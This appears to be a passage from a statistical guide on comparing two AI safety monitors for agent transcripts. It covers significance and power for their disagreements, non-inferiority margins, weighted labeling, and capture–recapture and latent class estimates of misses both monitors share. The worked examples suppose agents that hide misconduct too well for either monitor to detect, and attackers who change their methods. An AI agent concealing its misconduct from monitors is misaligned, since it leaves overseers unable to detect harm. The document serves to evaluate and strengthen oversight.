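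The difference h10 − h01 is 30. When disagreements are rare, its variance is almost exactly h10 + h01 = 90, so the 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × √90, or about 11 to 49. This interval is for the average number of extra harmful transcripts that A would catch per 100,000 from the same traffic. The gap in next month's batch will also vary by chance, which doubles the variance, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 56. The interval for A's extra false alarms is 270 ± 48 per 100,000.

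Sampling error also affects the break-even point of nine false alarms per miss. *Comparing the Expected Misclassification Cost for Two Classifiers* (Troendle, Yu and colleagues) recommends testing the difference in expected cost and reporting the range of cost ratios for which the test is significant. In the running example, B's expected cost is significantly lower only if a miss is as bad as fewer than about 5 false alarms, and A's is significantly lower only if a miss is as bad as more than about 24. Between those values, the 700 labels aren't enough to tell which monitor has the lower expected cost. The values 5 and 24 are also the limits of a 95% interval for the number of extra false alarms per extra catch. Chock and colleagues also derive an interval for this ratio.

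### How many harmful disagreements are enough

If there are five harmful disagreements and A caught all of them, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. With six, it is 2/2⁶ = 0.031. An exact test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six harmful disagreements to detect a difference in FNR, and if there are only six, they must all go the same way. The chi-square version would reject after four in the same direction, but that happens one time in eight even when each disagreement is equally likely to favor either monitor.

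A team planning a comparison needs to know its power, which is the probability of a significant result if there really is a difference. Let s be the true share of harmful disagreements that are A's catches. The chi-square form at the 5% level has 80% power if the number of harmful disagreements is about

n = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))]² / (s − ½)²

A 2-to-1 split (s = 2/3) requires n = 69, a 3-to-2 split requires 194, and a 55-to-45 split requires 783. The exact test needs a somewhat larger n. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gets 63 for the 2-to-1 split because it uses a slightly simpler formula without a separate variance for the null hypothesis.

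These counts include only harmful disagreements, and reviewers have to read many benign ones to find them. In the running example, 90 of 700 disagreements were harmful, so finding 69 takes about 540 labels, or 270 hours at half an hour each. Finding 194 would take about 1,500 disagreements, more than twice as many as the batch contains, so the team would have to collect more traffic. Benign disagreements are usually plentiful, so a comparison will often have plenty of statistical power to detect a difference in false alarms but too little to detect one in misses.

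Underpowered comparisons are common in AI evaluation. Kotawala checked 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that 11 comparisons had too few questions to detect the gap between the models with 80% power. One gap, of 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, was significant by the chi-square form (p = 0.049) but not by the exact form (p = 0.054). Reliably detecting a gap of that size would have taken about twice as many questions.

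### No significant difference and no important difference

Suppose a smaller batch had contained only 12 harmful disagreements, with 8 caught by A and 4 by B. The exact p would be 0.39, far from significant, but the split would still be 2 to 1, with a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.6 to 6.6. With so few cases, the nonsignificant result would not be evidence that the monitors miss equally often.

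This mistake is easy to make even in careful studies. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) hypothesized that a junior radiologist's specificity would be "statistically equivalent" with and without AI assistance, and planned to test this with an ordinary McNemar's test. Only 63 of the 100 patients had no aneurysm, so the test could have missed a fairly large change in specificity, and a nonsignificant result could not have confirmed the hypothesis.

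To show that a cheaper monitor is good enough, a team needs a non-inferiority test. The team first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The null hypothesis is that B is worse than A by at least the margin, and the team rejects it if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. In the running example, the interval for B's extra misses is 11 to 49 per 100,000 transcripts, so B is non-inferior with a margin of 50 but not with a margin of 40. B is also significantly worse than A whatever the margin, since the interval is entirely above zero. Both results can hold because a loss can be greater than zero and still small enough for the team to accept.

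A margin of 0.1 points of accuracy is looser than it sounds, because in this batch it equals 100 transcripts, more than all the harmful disagreements combined. Most teams would want a margin in FNR points, but that requires an estimate of H, the total number of harmful transcripts. If reviewers have also labeled the agreed-flagged cases, the team can instead use the relative TPR, which is 0.90 for B compared with A (95% interval about 0.84 to 0.96). B would therefore pass if the team required it to catch at least 80% as many harmful transcripts as A, and fail if the team required 90%. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the traditional practice of testing sensitivity and specificity separately for non-inferiority, so that a gain on one can't make up for a loss on the other.

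The standard procedure is valid only if the team sets the margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards the team can always find a margin that B passes. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins chosen after seeing the data. These methods use e-values, which measure evidence against the null hypothesis and average at most 1 if it is true.

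If each new monitor is slightly worse than the last but within the margin, ten successive replacements can add up to a loss of nearly ten margins. Balachandran calls this "bio-creep" and credits earlier work on it to Feng and colleagues. Comparing each candidate with the original monitor as well as its predecessor would reveal the decline.

Sometimes there are no disagreements. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, tested systems that search emergency medical charts for errors in giving epinephrine. They report that on 300 charts, their final system and a simpler version had no discordant pairs, meaning no chart that one got right and the other got wrong. McNemar's statistic is then 0/0, and Fagerland and colleagues set p to 1 in such cases. The counts show that the two systems were right on the same charts, but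 they don't measure accuracy, since both systems could have been right on all 300 charts or on none.

Agreement on all 300 charts would still be evidence that the systems have similar accuracy. If the charts are a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the rate of disagreement is about 1%, so the accuracies can't differ by much more than a percentage point. The false negative rates could differ by more, up to 14 points if only 20 of the charts contained an error.

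However, this study's accuracies and discordant counts can't describe the same predictions. It reports that the two systems had accuracies of 85% and 72% on overdoses, a difference of about 39 charts out of 300. The difference in accuracy multiplied by the number of cases must equal the difference between the two discordant counts, which is zero here. Readers can run this check on any published comparison that gives both accuracies and discordant counts.

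### What makes the p-value wrong

A team can get a misleading p-value from how it collected the cases or chose when to stop, even if every label is correct.

McNemar's test treats each disagreement as an independent coin toss. Agent transcripts often aren't independent, because one agent may repeat the same trick many times, and a monitor that catches it once will probably catch it every time. Suppose the 90 harmful disagreements came from just 18 agents, with five transcripts each, and that the same monitor caught all five. There are then really 18 coin tosses, which went 12 to 6, and χ² drops from 10 to 2. To correct for this, the team can calculate d for each agent, the number of harmful transcripts that only A caught minus the number that only B caught, and use

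χ² = (Σd)² / Σd²

This equals the ordinary statistic when every agent contributes one disagreement, and it is reliable only with a reasonable number of agents. The same correction works for users or accounts. When Kotawala accounted for similarity between questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved comparisons on one benchmark rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

Tuning thresholds on the test batch is another source of error. If a team tries several thresholds for B and keeps the one that compares best with A, some of B's apparent advantage is luck that won't recur. Fixing both thresholds on earlier traffic avoids this. The team also has to test the monitors at the thresholds it plans to use. The Stata tutorial reports 81 errors for gradient boosting and 104 for the random forest, at thresholds chosen to maximize F1 on the test data. But its McNemar's test uses predictions with 80 and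 85 errors, presumably because they come from different thresholds, so the test result doesn't apply to the error rates it reports.

A team comparing two ways of training a monitor may retrain both on several splits of one dataset. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn against adding up the McNemar statistics from such splits, because the training sets overlap. In *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, they instead combine the results into a single table with a smaller effective sample size.

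Reviewers who check the p-value as they label, and stop when it falls below 0.05, will get too many false positives. With ten evenly spaced checks, about 19% of comparisons between equally good monitors give a false positive, instead of 5%. The simplest fix is to set the number of labels in advance. The team can still stop early if the remaining labels can't change whether the result is significant. For example, if it plans to collect 90 harmful disagreements and use the exact test, a monitor must be right on 55 of them for a significant lead, so the team can stop as soon as one monitor reaches 55. More generally, *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any valid test with a fixed maximum number of observations has a sequential version that allows stopping at any time and gives the same result as the original if it runs to the end. Testing with no maximum makes significance harder to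 reach, and in Kotawala's analysis it roughly doubled the threshold.

### Labeling a sample of the disagreements

A team that doesn't have time to label all 700 disagreements can label a random half and run McNemar's test as usual, but with less power. It would find about 30 harmful A-only cases and 15 harmful B-only cases, so χ² would be about 5 instead of 10.

McNemar's test can mislead if the team samples the two kinds of disagreement at different rates. Suppose the team labels half of the 500 A-only cases and all 200 B-only cases, and finds about 30 harmful cases in each group. McNemar's statistic is then about zero. The monitors appear to have the same FNR only because about half of the harmful cases that A alone flagged were never labeled.

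Weighting each labeled case by one over its probability of selection corrects this. Each harmful A-only case counts as 2, which restores the estimate of 60 against 30. The variance is the sum of the squared weights, 30 × 2² + 30 × 1² = 150, so z is 30/√150, or about 2.4, and p is 0.014. This result is weaker than the one from labeling everything, as expected with fewer labeled cases.

Alonzo (2005), in *Verification bias‐corrected estimators of the relative true and false positive rates*, developed corrected estimates of the relative TPR and FPR for medical studies in which the share of patients with a confirmed diagnosis depends on their test results. In simulations, the estimates worked well if, among patients with the same combination of test results, selection for confirmation was unrelated to who was ill. They could fail otherwise. For example, if long transcripts are more often harmful,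 weights would not help a team whose reviewers skipped the longest ones.

Since weights can undo unequal sampling, a team is free to sample unequally on purpose and spend its labels where they are most informative. The idea of choosing labels to maximize the power of a test goes back at least to Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*. They proved that, for large samples, the best probability of selecting a case x is proportional to

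p(x) × √E[(loss of A − loss of B − Δ)² | x]

where p(x) is how common the case is in the test distribution and Δ is the overall difference in average loss. On an agreed case the two losses cancel, so only Δ remains under the square root. Δ is small when the models are close, so the method rarely selects such cases. The simplest variant ignores them completely and samples uniformly from the disagreements. In experiments that included spam filtering, the full method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling from all cases to pick the better of two models equally often. The simplest variant did almost as well.

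That method maximizes power for the pooled comparison. A safety team can adapt the formula by counting only misses as losses. When harm is rare, the best probability of selecting a disagreement for review is then roughly proportional to the square root of the chance that the case is harmful. For example, a transcript with a 36% chance of being harmful should be three times as likely to go to a reviewer as one with a 4% chance. These chances can be rough guesses, for instance from a third monitor, because the weights correct for whatever selection probabilities the team used.

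Later researchers have extended active comparison to larger sets of models. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, use agreement and disagreement among many classifiers to choose which case to label next, and update their estimate of which classifier is best after each label. On 26 tasks, this reduced the labels needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) adapts the method of Sawade and colleagues to free-form text by measuring how similar the responses are, since two answers are rarely identical. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) considers cases that arrive one at a time, and includes a baseline that requests labels at random but only when the models' answers differ substantially. These methods aim to find the best model, which takes fewer labels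 than measuring how much better it is.

Balachandran's method is closer to what a team replacing a monitor needs. It labels a weighted sample of the disagreements and keeps a running interval for the difference in average loss, and the interval stays valid whenever the team stops. The new model passes once the interval rules out an increase in average loss above a tolerance, as in a non-inferiority test. Among the updates that needed labels, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling cases at random. Of the harmless updates, 56% needed no labels, because the models disagreed on so few cases that the difference could not exceed the tolerance.

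Approving a safety monitor without labels would be risky. A and B disagree on 0.7% of transcripts, so a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy would allow the team to adopt B without reading any of them. But all 500 A-only transcripts could be harmful, and B would miss them. The team can avoid this risk by counting only misses as losses and setting the tolerance at, say, 50 extra misses per 100,000 transcripts, or 0.05%. Since 0.7% is well above that, reviewers would have to label some of the disagreements. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the tolerance, so halving the tolerance to 25 extra misses would require about four times as many.

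## Models that estimate the errors two monitors share

Significance tests measure how much of a gap could be due to chance, but they don't estimate h00, the number of shared misses. If a team could infer h00 from existing labels, it wouldn't have to read any of the 99,000 transcripts that both monitors cleared. Medical statisticians have tried for decades to make the same inference about people whose screening tests are all negative.

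The two monitors' verdicts and the true status sort transcripts into eight groups. The groups' shares add up to one, so finding all eight takes seven independent numbers. The verdicts give three and the labels on the disagreements give two more, which leaves h11 and h00 unknown. Reading the 300 transcripts that both monitors flagged gives a sixth number, h11 = 240. The seventh, h00, has to come from more labels or from an assumption. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) describe the same gap in medicine in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*. They call the disease rate among people who are negative on both tests "not identifiable", meaning that different values of it predict exactly the same observations.

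### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish. The same reasoning works for two monitors if they search for harm independently. B caught 270 harmful transcripts, of which A also caught 240, or 89%. If A catches 89% of all harmful transcripts, then its 300 catches imply a total of 337.5. The reviewers already know about 330, so the monitors share about 7.5 misses. In general,

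h00 = h10·h01 / h11 = 60 × 30 / 240 = 7.5

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies this formula to deaths that appear in neither official nor church records. In *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, Goldberg and Wittes (1978) applied the method to screening programs that don't follow up people with negative results. They tested it on a breast cancer program, where four rounds of examinations and long-term follow-up supported its usefulness. But their method requires at least two independent ways of detecting the disease.

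For monitors, independence would mean that A is as likely to catch a harmful transcript that B missed as one that B caught. This assumption fails if some harmful transcripts are harder than others for both monitors to catch. Suppose the batch also contains 262 transcripts in which an agent hid its misconduct too well for either monitor to detect. The verdicts and labels would be the same, so capture–recapture would still estimate 7.5 shared misses when the true number was about 270.

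The odds ratio measures how strongly the monitors' catches go together:

odds ratio = h11·h00 / (h10·h01)

The odds ratio between the two monitors' catches equals 1 if they catch harmful transcripts independently. With 20 shared misses, the odds ratio is 2.7, and B catches 80% of the harmful transcripts that A catches but only 60% of those that A misses. With 270 shared misses, it is 36, and B catches only 10% of those that A misses. Both cases fit the observed counts perfectly. The usual 95% interval for the capture–recapture estimate, about 1 to 14 shared misses, excludes both because it accounts for chance but not for correlation between the monitors.

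Positive correlation, which there are good reasons to expect, makes the estimate too low. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) explains that several tests may miss the same mild infections, and that tests working on similar principles may react to the same unrelated condition. Correlation can also come from how cases are recorded. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers.

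*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the true status is known. Patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the ten who had cancer, eight tested positive both times, one only the first time, none only the second time, and one neither time. Capture–recapture would estimate 1 × 0 / 8 = 0 shared misses, when there was one. Ten cancers are too few to measure the bias, but repeating a test is a poor substitute for an independent search.

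### Different assumptions, the same fit

One way to relax independence is to use the monitors' correlation on benign cases to estimate their correlation on harmful ones. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that screening data often don't support independence. In the running example, false alarms clearly aren't independent. A raises 500 and B raises 230 among nearly 100,000 benign transcripts, so independent monitors would share about one, but A and B share 60. Böhning and Patilea therefore allow correlation but assume that it takes the same form in people with and without the disease. The benign and harmful transcripts that both monitors cleared total 99,000, so this assumption is enough to determine h00.

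"The same correlation" can mean several things. Fanshawe and colleagues describe one version that keeps the odds ratio the same in both groups, and another that keeps P(A flags | B flags) / P(A flags) the same in both. The latter ratio measures how much more often A flags the cases B flags than it flags cases overall.

| Assumption | Shared misses | TPR of A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors catch harm independently | 7.5 | 89% |
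| Same odds ratio for harmful and benign | 592 | 33% |
| Same ratio of flag probabilities for harmful and benign | 14,642 | 2% |

All three assumptions reproduce every observed count exactly. The last is easy to rule out because it requires A to be 44 times as likely to flag a harmful transcript that B flags as to flag a harmful transcript in general. A ratio that high is possible for benign transcripts, which A rarely flags, but for harmful ones A's TPR would have to be below 1/44. The second assumption is harder to rule out. Böhning and Patilea report that their estimators beat older ones in several screening studies where every subject's disease status was known, but those results don't show that an odds ratio measured on false alarms is a reliable guide to misses in agent transcripts. According to Liu and colleagues, another group proposed five models of this kind, and all five have the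 same maximum likelihood, so they can't be distinguished by testing their fit.

Liu and colleagues prefer to start with a prior distribution over plausible sensitivities (TPRs) and update it with the data. In their example, 5,727 people took two stool tests for bowel tumors. Anyone positive on either test was offered a colonoscopy or other examination. The examinations found 29 people with tumors, and 5,360 people were negative on both tests. With priors that put both sensitivities above 80%, the estimate for one of the tests was 87%, which implies roughly 2 people with missed tumors. With priors that allowed values as low as 10%, the estimate was 25%, which implies roughly 45. When the prior allowed any sensitivity, the 95% interval ran from under 1% to 97%.

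Liu and colleagues warn that the priors on sensitivity must be reasonable. There may be good evidence for such priors when the test is a long-established medical one, but a safety team would have to take its prior from benchmarks, where harmful cases may be much easier to recognize than in its own traffic. The estimate would then depend mostly on the benchmarks and not on the 1,000 labels.

### Latent class models

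A latent class model treats the true status of each case as a hidden variable and estimates error rates from the pattern of verdicts, without any labels. In the simplest version, the monitors' errors are independent once the true status is fixed, a condition that statisticians call conditional independence. If π is the prevalence, then

P(both flag) = π·TPR(A)·TPR(B) + (1 − π)·FPR(A)·FPR(B)

with similar equations for the other three combinations of verdicts. There are five unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates for each monitor, but the verdicts supply only three independent numbers.

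Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six numbers and six unknowns. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would only repeat the equations from the first. A team comparing monitors could use transcripts from ordinary accounts as one population and transcripts from accounts under suspicion as the other. But the method also assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both populations, and harmful transcripts from suspicious accounts may be easier to catch because they are more blatant.

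Even when the numbers of equations and unknowns match, the estimates can be very imprecise. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application to 411 American trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict, with burglary and car theft as the two populations. The model estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

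Vacek (1985) dropped conditional independence by adding a covariance term c for the harmful cases:

P(both flag | harmful) = TPR(A)·TPR(B) + c

A similar term for the benign cases brings the total to seven unknowns in one population, as many as in the full table of verdicts and true status. Adding both terms to Hui and Walter's design gives eight unknowns, with still only six numbers to estimate them from. But leaving the terms out can make the monitors look much better than they are. A latent class model fits two groups of cases that explain why the verdicts agree, so it tends to put harmful cases in the benign group when every monitor clears them.

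Spencer gives two examples in which researchers could check the model's answers against the truth. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests.

| Hearing test | FNR from the model | True FNR | FPR from the model | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The model estimated that the most direct question missed 2.1% of those who had, but university records showed that it missed 26.2%. Presumably many graduates who hid a bad grade on one question hid it on the others too, so the model counted them as never having received one.

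Adding a correlation to the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the analyst has to choose its form. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, checking how well each model fits the data may not reveal which choice is wrong. Koukounari and colleagues cite findings that two common forms of correlation are usually very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

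### Limits that don't require independence

Some conclusions follow from the counts alone. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo grade another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. They wanted to determine, without an answer key, whether each grader could be right about more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones.

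Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, so it could meet this standard only if fewer than 54 were incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo marked 47 as correct, so it could meet the standard only if fewer than 94 were correct, which would leave at least 188 incorrect. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one grader failed to meet the standard. The answer key shows that both failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers.

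This proof assumes nothing about how the graders' errors are related, but it works only when graders disagree a lot. A and B flag 800 and 500 of 100,000 transcripts, and if fewer than 1,000 are harmful, both could be catching more than half of them. The alarm would therefore not go off, even if both monitors miss nearly all the harmful transcripts. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states that if two experts agree completely, their answers cannot rule out any evaluation of them, including one in which both are always wrong.

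Labeling every flagged transcript tightens these limits, but A's TPR could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 91%. If the team has solid evidence that B catches more than half of all harm, then H is below 540 and there are fewer than 210 shared misses. But this limits A's TPR by relying on a belief about B's, which needs evidence from another source.

A more practical approach is to choose a range of odds ratios and calculate the results across that range. In the running example, h00 is 7.5 times the odds ratio.

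| Odds ratio | Shared misses | TPR of A | TPR of B | FNR of B − FNR of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 89% | 80% | 8.9 points |
| 2.7 | 20 | 86% | 77% | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 75 | 74% | 67% | 7.4 points |
| 36 | 270 | 50% | 45% | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 750 | 28% | 25% | 2.8 points |

If the team is confident that the odds ratio is between 1 and 10, the gap between the monitors' FNRs is between 7.4 and 8.9 points, which may be precise enough for a decision. If the team would accept B only with a gap of 5 points or less, the odds ratio has to be at least 36 for B to qualify. B would then qualify only because both monitors miss at least half of the harm, which is not a good reason to adopt it. The F1 ranking is less sensitive to the odds ratio, since B scores higher unless the ratio is above about 249.

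Choosing the range of correlations to test is the hard part. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend varying the correlation within its possible limits when nobody has measured it. For the stool test, they used the first round of results to predict what share of cancers two rounds would catch. Correlations from 0 to 0.75 gave predictions from 99% down to 92%. The two rounds caught 90%, slightly below every prediction, although with ten cancers the 95% interval was 60% to 98%. A team comparing monitors could start from measured error correlations between similar AI models, and should probably include values well above them.

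### What a third monitor can add

Defenders of these models argue that it is sometimes reasonable to assume that tests make errors independently, and that using more tests makes it possible to check this assumption. Koukounari and colleagues consider the assumption more plausible when tests use different technologies or measure different features of a disease. By that reasoning, a probe and a transcript monitor should fit the assumption better than two guard models trained on the same data, though the probe and the transcript monitor could still both miss a well-hidden attack.

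With three conditionally independent monitors, a latent class model for one population has seven unknowns and seven independent observed frequencies from which to calculate them. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that the equations then have an exact solution, apart from a second one with the two labels swapped. The solution sometimes contains impossible values, such as complex numbers, which show that the errors were not independent. Their arithmetic graders produce such a result. Claude Haiku and Mistral Large each agree with GPT-4 Turbo more often than chance would predict, but agree with each other slightly less often than chance would predict, and no three independent graders can have exactly that pattern. However, Claude Haiku and Mistral Large agree on 132 of the 281 answers, where chance would predict about 136, and random variation could easily explain so small a difference. A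 solution without impossible values wouldn't prove that the errors were independent either.

With four or more monitors, there are more observed counts than parameters to estimate, so the model can be tested against the data. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* fitted an independence model to five tests for a bacterial infection. The model predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five tests, but 69 were, which is strong evidence against the model. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, however, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods.

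Such checks often fail to locate the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. In about 500,000 simulated datasets, three standard checks identified the correlated pair 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests as correlated 50% to 65% of the time. Checks of overall fit did better, detecting a problem in 65% to 74% of datasets. The independence model typically overstated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by about 9 percentage points.

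A third monitor is more useful when reviewers also label the cases it flags. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* illustrates this with three lists of breast cancer patients. Capture–recapture on the lists from screening and from hospital team meetings gave an estimated total of 958 patients, while the two pairings with the pathology register gave 766 and 814. Among patients in the register, the screening and meeting lists had an odds ratio of 0.52, meaning they overlapped less than independent lists would, which explains the high estimate. Combining these two lists into one and comparing it with the register gave an estimate of 803.

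Suppose A and B share 270 misses, and the team adds a monitor C that catches a third of all harmful transcripts, regardless of what A and B do. Reviewers read everything C flags and find 80 harmful transcripts that both A and B caught, 20 that only A caught, 10 that only B caught, and 90 that both missed. The odds ratio among these is 80 × 90 / (20 × 10) = 36, which correctly gives 270 shared misses. If C instead catches only a tenth of the transcripts that A and B both miss, but still a third of the others, reviewers find 27 shared misses. The odds ratio is then 10.8 and the estimate is 81, which is far too low but much closer than 7.5. Even without a model, the team knows that A and B share at least the 27 misses that reviewers found.

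Labeling some cases can also improve a latent class model directly. Koukounari and colleagues simulated tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and found that the models fitted poorly when the disease was rare. They concluded that researchers then need to establish the true status of some patients to reduce the bias. Harm is usually rare in AI traffic too, so a team would need at least some labels on transcripts that both monitors cleared. If it chooses those transcripts at random, it can estimate h00 from them without modeling how the monitors' errors are related.

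## Trials on fully labeled data with the agreement labels hidden

A team that labels only disagreements can't check its conclusions against the labels of the other cases. Researchers can run this check on a dataset in which every case is already labeled. They hide the labels, run two models on the cases, reveal the labels only where the models disagree, and work out what conclusions those labels support. Then they reveal the remaining labels and see whether those conclusions hold. Disagreement labels can in principle leave the ranking of two models undetermined, and these trials measure how often that happens with real models.

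The main published trials tested models that classify malware, network attacks, survey respondents, images, short texts and heart rhythms, not AI safety monitors on live traffic. The malware and network data are probably the closest to a monitor's job, because attackers try to avoid detection there too. The trials also treat the known labels as correct, so a model that gets a mislabeled case right is counted as wrong. This means the trials can't measure how mistakes by human reviewers would affect a comparison.

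### Accuracy

Labeling all the disagreements between two models always determines which is more accurate, but a trial can measure how many of those disagreements somebody has to read. In *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers based on simulated quantum computations with 115 conventional ones, in batches of 500 cases. They wanted to rule out that a quantum classifier beat the best conventional one by more than one percentage point in accuracy.

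The number of disagreements limits how far one classifier can lead the other in accuracy, even before anyone reads a label. If two classifiers disagree on 25 of 500 cases, neither can be more than 5 percentage points ahead. Each disagreement that the conventional classifier gets right turns a possible win for the quantum classifier into a loss, which lowers the quantum classifier's maximum lead by 2/500, or 0.4 points. Ten such labels lower it to 1 point.

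Sixteen comparisons on malware and network-attack data took between 0 and 33 labels each, with a median of 13. Choosing cases without looking at the predictions took a median of 245.5 labels. Choosing at random among the disagreements that could still lower the maximum did about as well as a more elaborate rule, so most of the saving came from skipping cases that couldn't lower it. The researchers then made 20 more comparisons on diabetes and food-stamp data, withholding the labels until every prediction was final. These took a median of 0 labels and at most 76. When the researchers revealed all the labels, they found that the quantum classifier was less accurate than the best conventional one in all 20 comparisons.

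A team with only two monitors shouldn't expect numbers this low. They were low here because one of the 115 conventional classifiers usually made almost the same predictions as the quantum classifier, and a single close match is enough to rule out a large lead.

Balachandran ran a larger trial, with 785 pairs of old and new models whose true difference in accuracy was known from full labels. The method processed the cases one at a time, with labels revealed only for those it selected. In the main test of 4,290 runs, its 95% interval excluded the true difference once. It raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 runs where the new model was at least 2 points worse, and in none of the 2,406 where the new model was no worse. A 95% interval can miss the true difference up to 5% of the time, so these intervals are wider than they have to be, and the method probably uses more labels than necessary.

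Seventy of the pairs were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of texts or the topics of news stories. The interval missed the true value in about 2% of those runs, which is within the guaranteed limit of 5%. Another test measured how many labels the method saves by sampling only disagreements. On 29 harmless updates with disagreement rates between 1% and 20%, it needed a median of 70 labels, while an otherwise similar version that could also sample agreed cases needed about 1,950.

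The results were worse when the data changed during a run. With sudden bursts of different cases, the interval excluded the average difference up to that point in 16% of runs. Restarting the interval every 2,000 cases reduced the errors, with 6.5% of the restarted intervals being wrong. Such changes matter for safety monitors because attackers change their methods and can send many similar requests in a short time.

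### How often the F1 ranking stays open

In a later study, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reused the quantum and conventional classifiers' predictions to measure how often the F1 ranking depends on cases where the two classifiers agree. In each of 36 settings with 500 cases each, they paired one quantum classifier with every conventional classifier that made distinct predictions, which gave 3,200 pairs in total. They developed their analysis on eight settings and reserved the other 28, which contained 2,399 pairs.

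For each pair of models, they revealed the labels of the disagreements and calculated the largest and smallest F1 differences that any labeling of the agreed cases could produce. In the reserved settings, either model could still be ahead by 0.01 or more in F1 in 20.5% of pairs, on average. Knowing how many of the 500 cases were positive cut this to 10.5%. For the other pairs, the disagreement labels were enough to choose a model whose F1 was certain to be within 0.01 of the better model's.

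These percentages count every ranking that some set of agreement labels could reverse, even if those labels are unlikely. They also depend on which models are compared, and many of the 3,200 pairs include a conventional classifier that nobody would deploy. When the researchers kept only the conventional classifier that had done best in validation, a reversal of this size remained possible in 6 of the 36 settings. When they kept only the one whose predictions were closest to the quantum classifier's, it remained possible in 3. A team choosing between two good monitors probably faces a situation closer to these. In the 58 pairs where both models flagged the same number of cases, the disagreement labels always determined the F1 ranking, which is mathematically guaranteed.

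### Joint and separate limits

The researchers calculated the limits on the F1 difference jointly, using the same hidden labels for both models. They compared these limits with the limits from calculating each model's F1 range separately and subtracting one range from the other.

| 28 reserved settings | Prevalence unknown | Prevalence known |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a certain choice within 0.01, joint limits | 79.5% | 89.5% |
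| Pairs with a certain choice within 0.01, separate limits | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Average width of the joint limits | 0.173 | 0.034 |
| Average width of the separate limits | 1.585 | 1.005 |

An F1 difference must lie between −1 and 1, a width of 2, so separate limits rule out very little. The reason is easiest to see in the running example after the first 700 labels.

| F1 of A minus F1 of B | Lowest | Highest |
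|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | −0.740 | 0.604 |
| Joint limits | −0.137 | 0.034 |

A's F1 is highest, at 0.605, if all 300 agreed-flagged transcripts are harmful and all 99,000 agreed-clear ones are benign. B's F1 is lowest, at 0.001, if all 300 are benign and all 99,000 are harmful. Bounding the two scores separately gives an upper limit of 0.604 on A's lead, which is the difference between these values, but no batch could produce both. When both scores use the same h11 and h00, A's largest possible lead is 0.034, at h11 = 0 and h00 = 134.

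The 700 labels don't determine which monitor has the higher F1, but they show that B's F1 is at most 0.034 lower than A's. A team willing to give up 0.05 could choose B at this point. If it calculated limits for each monitor's F1 separately, it would have to allow for a loss of 0.604.

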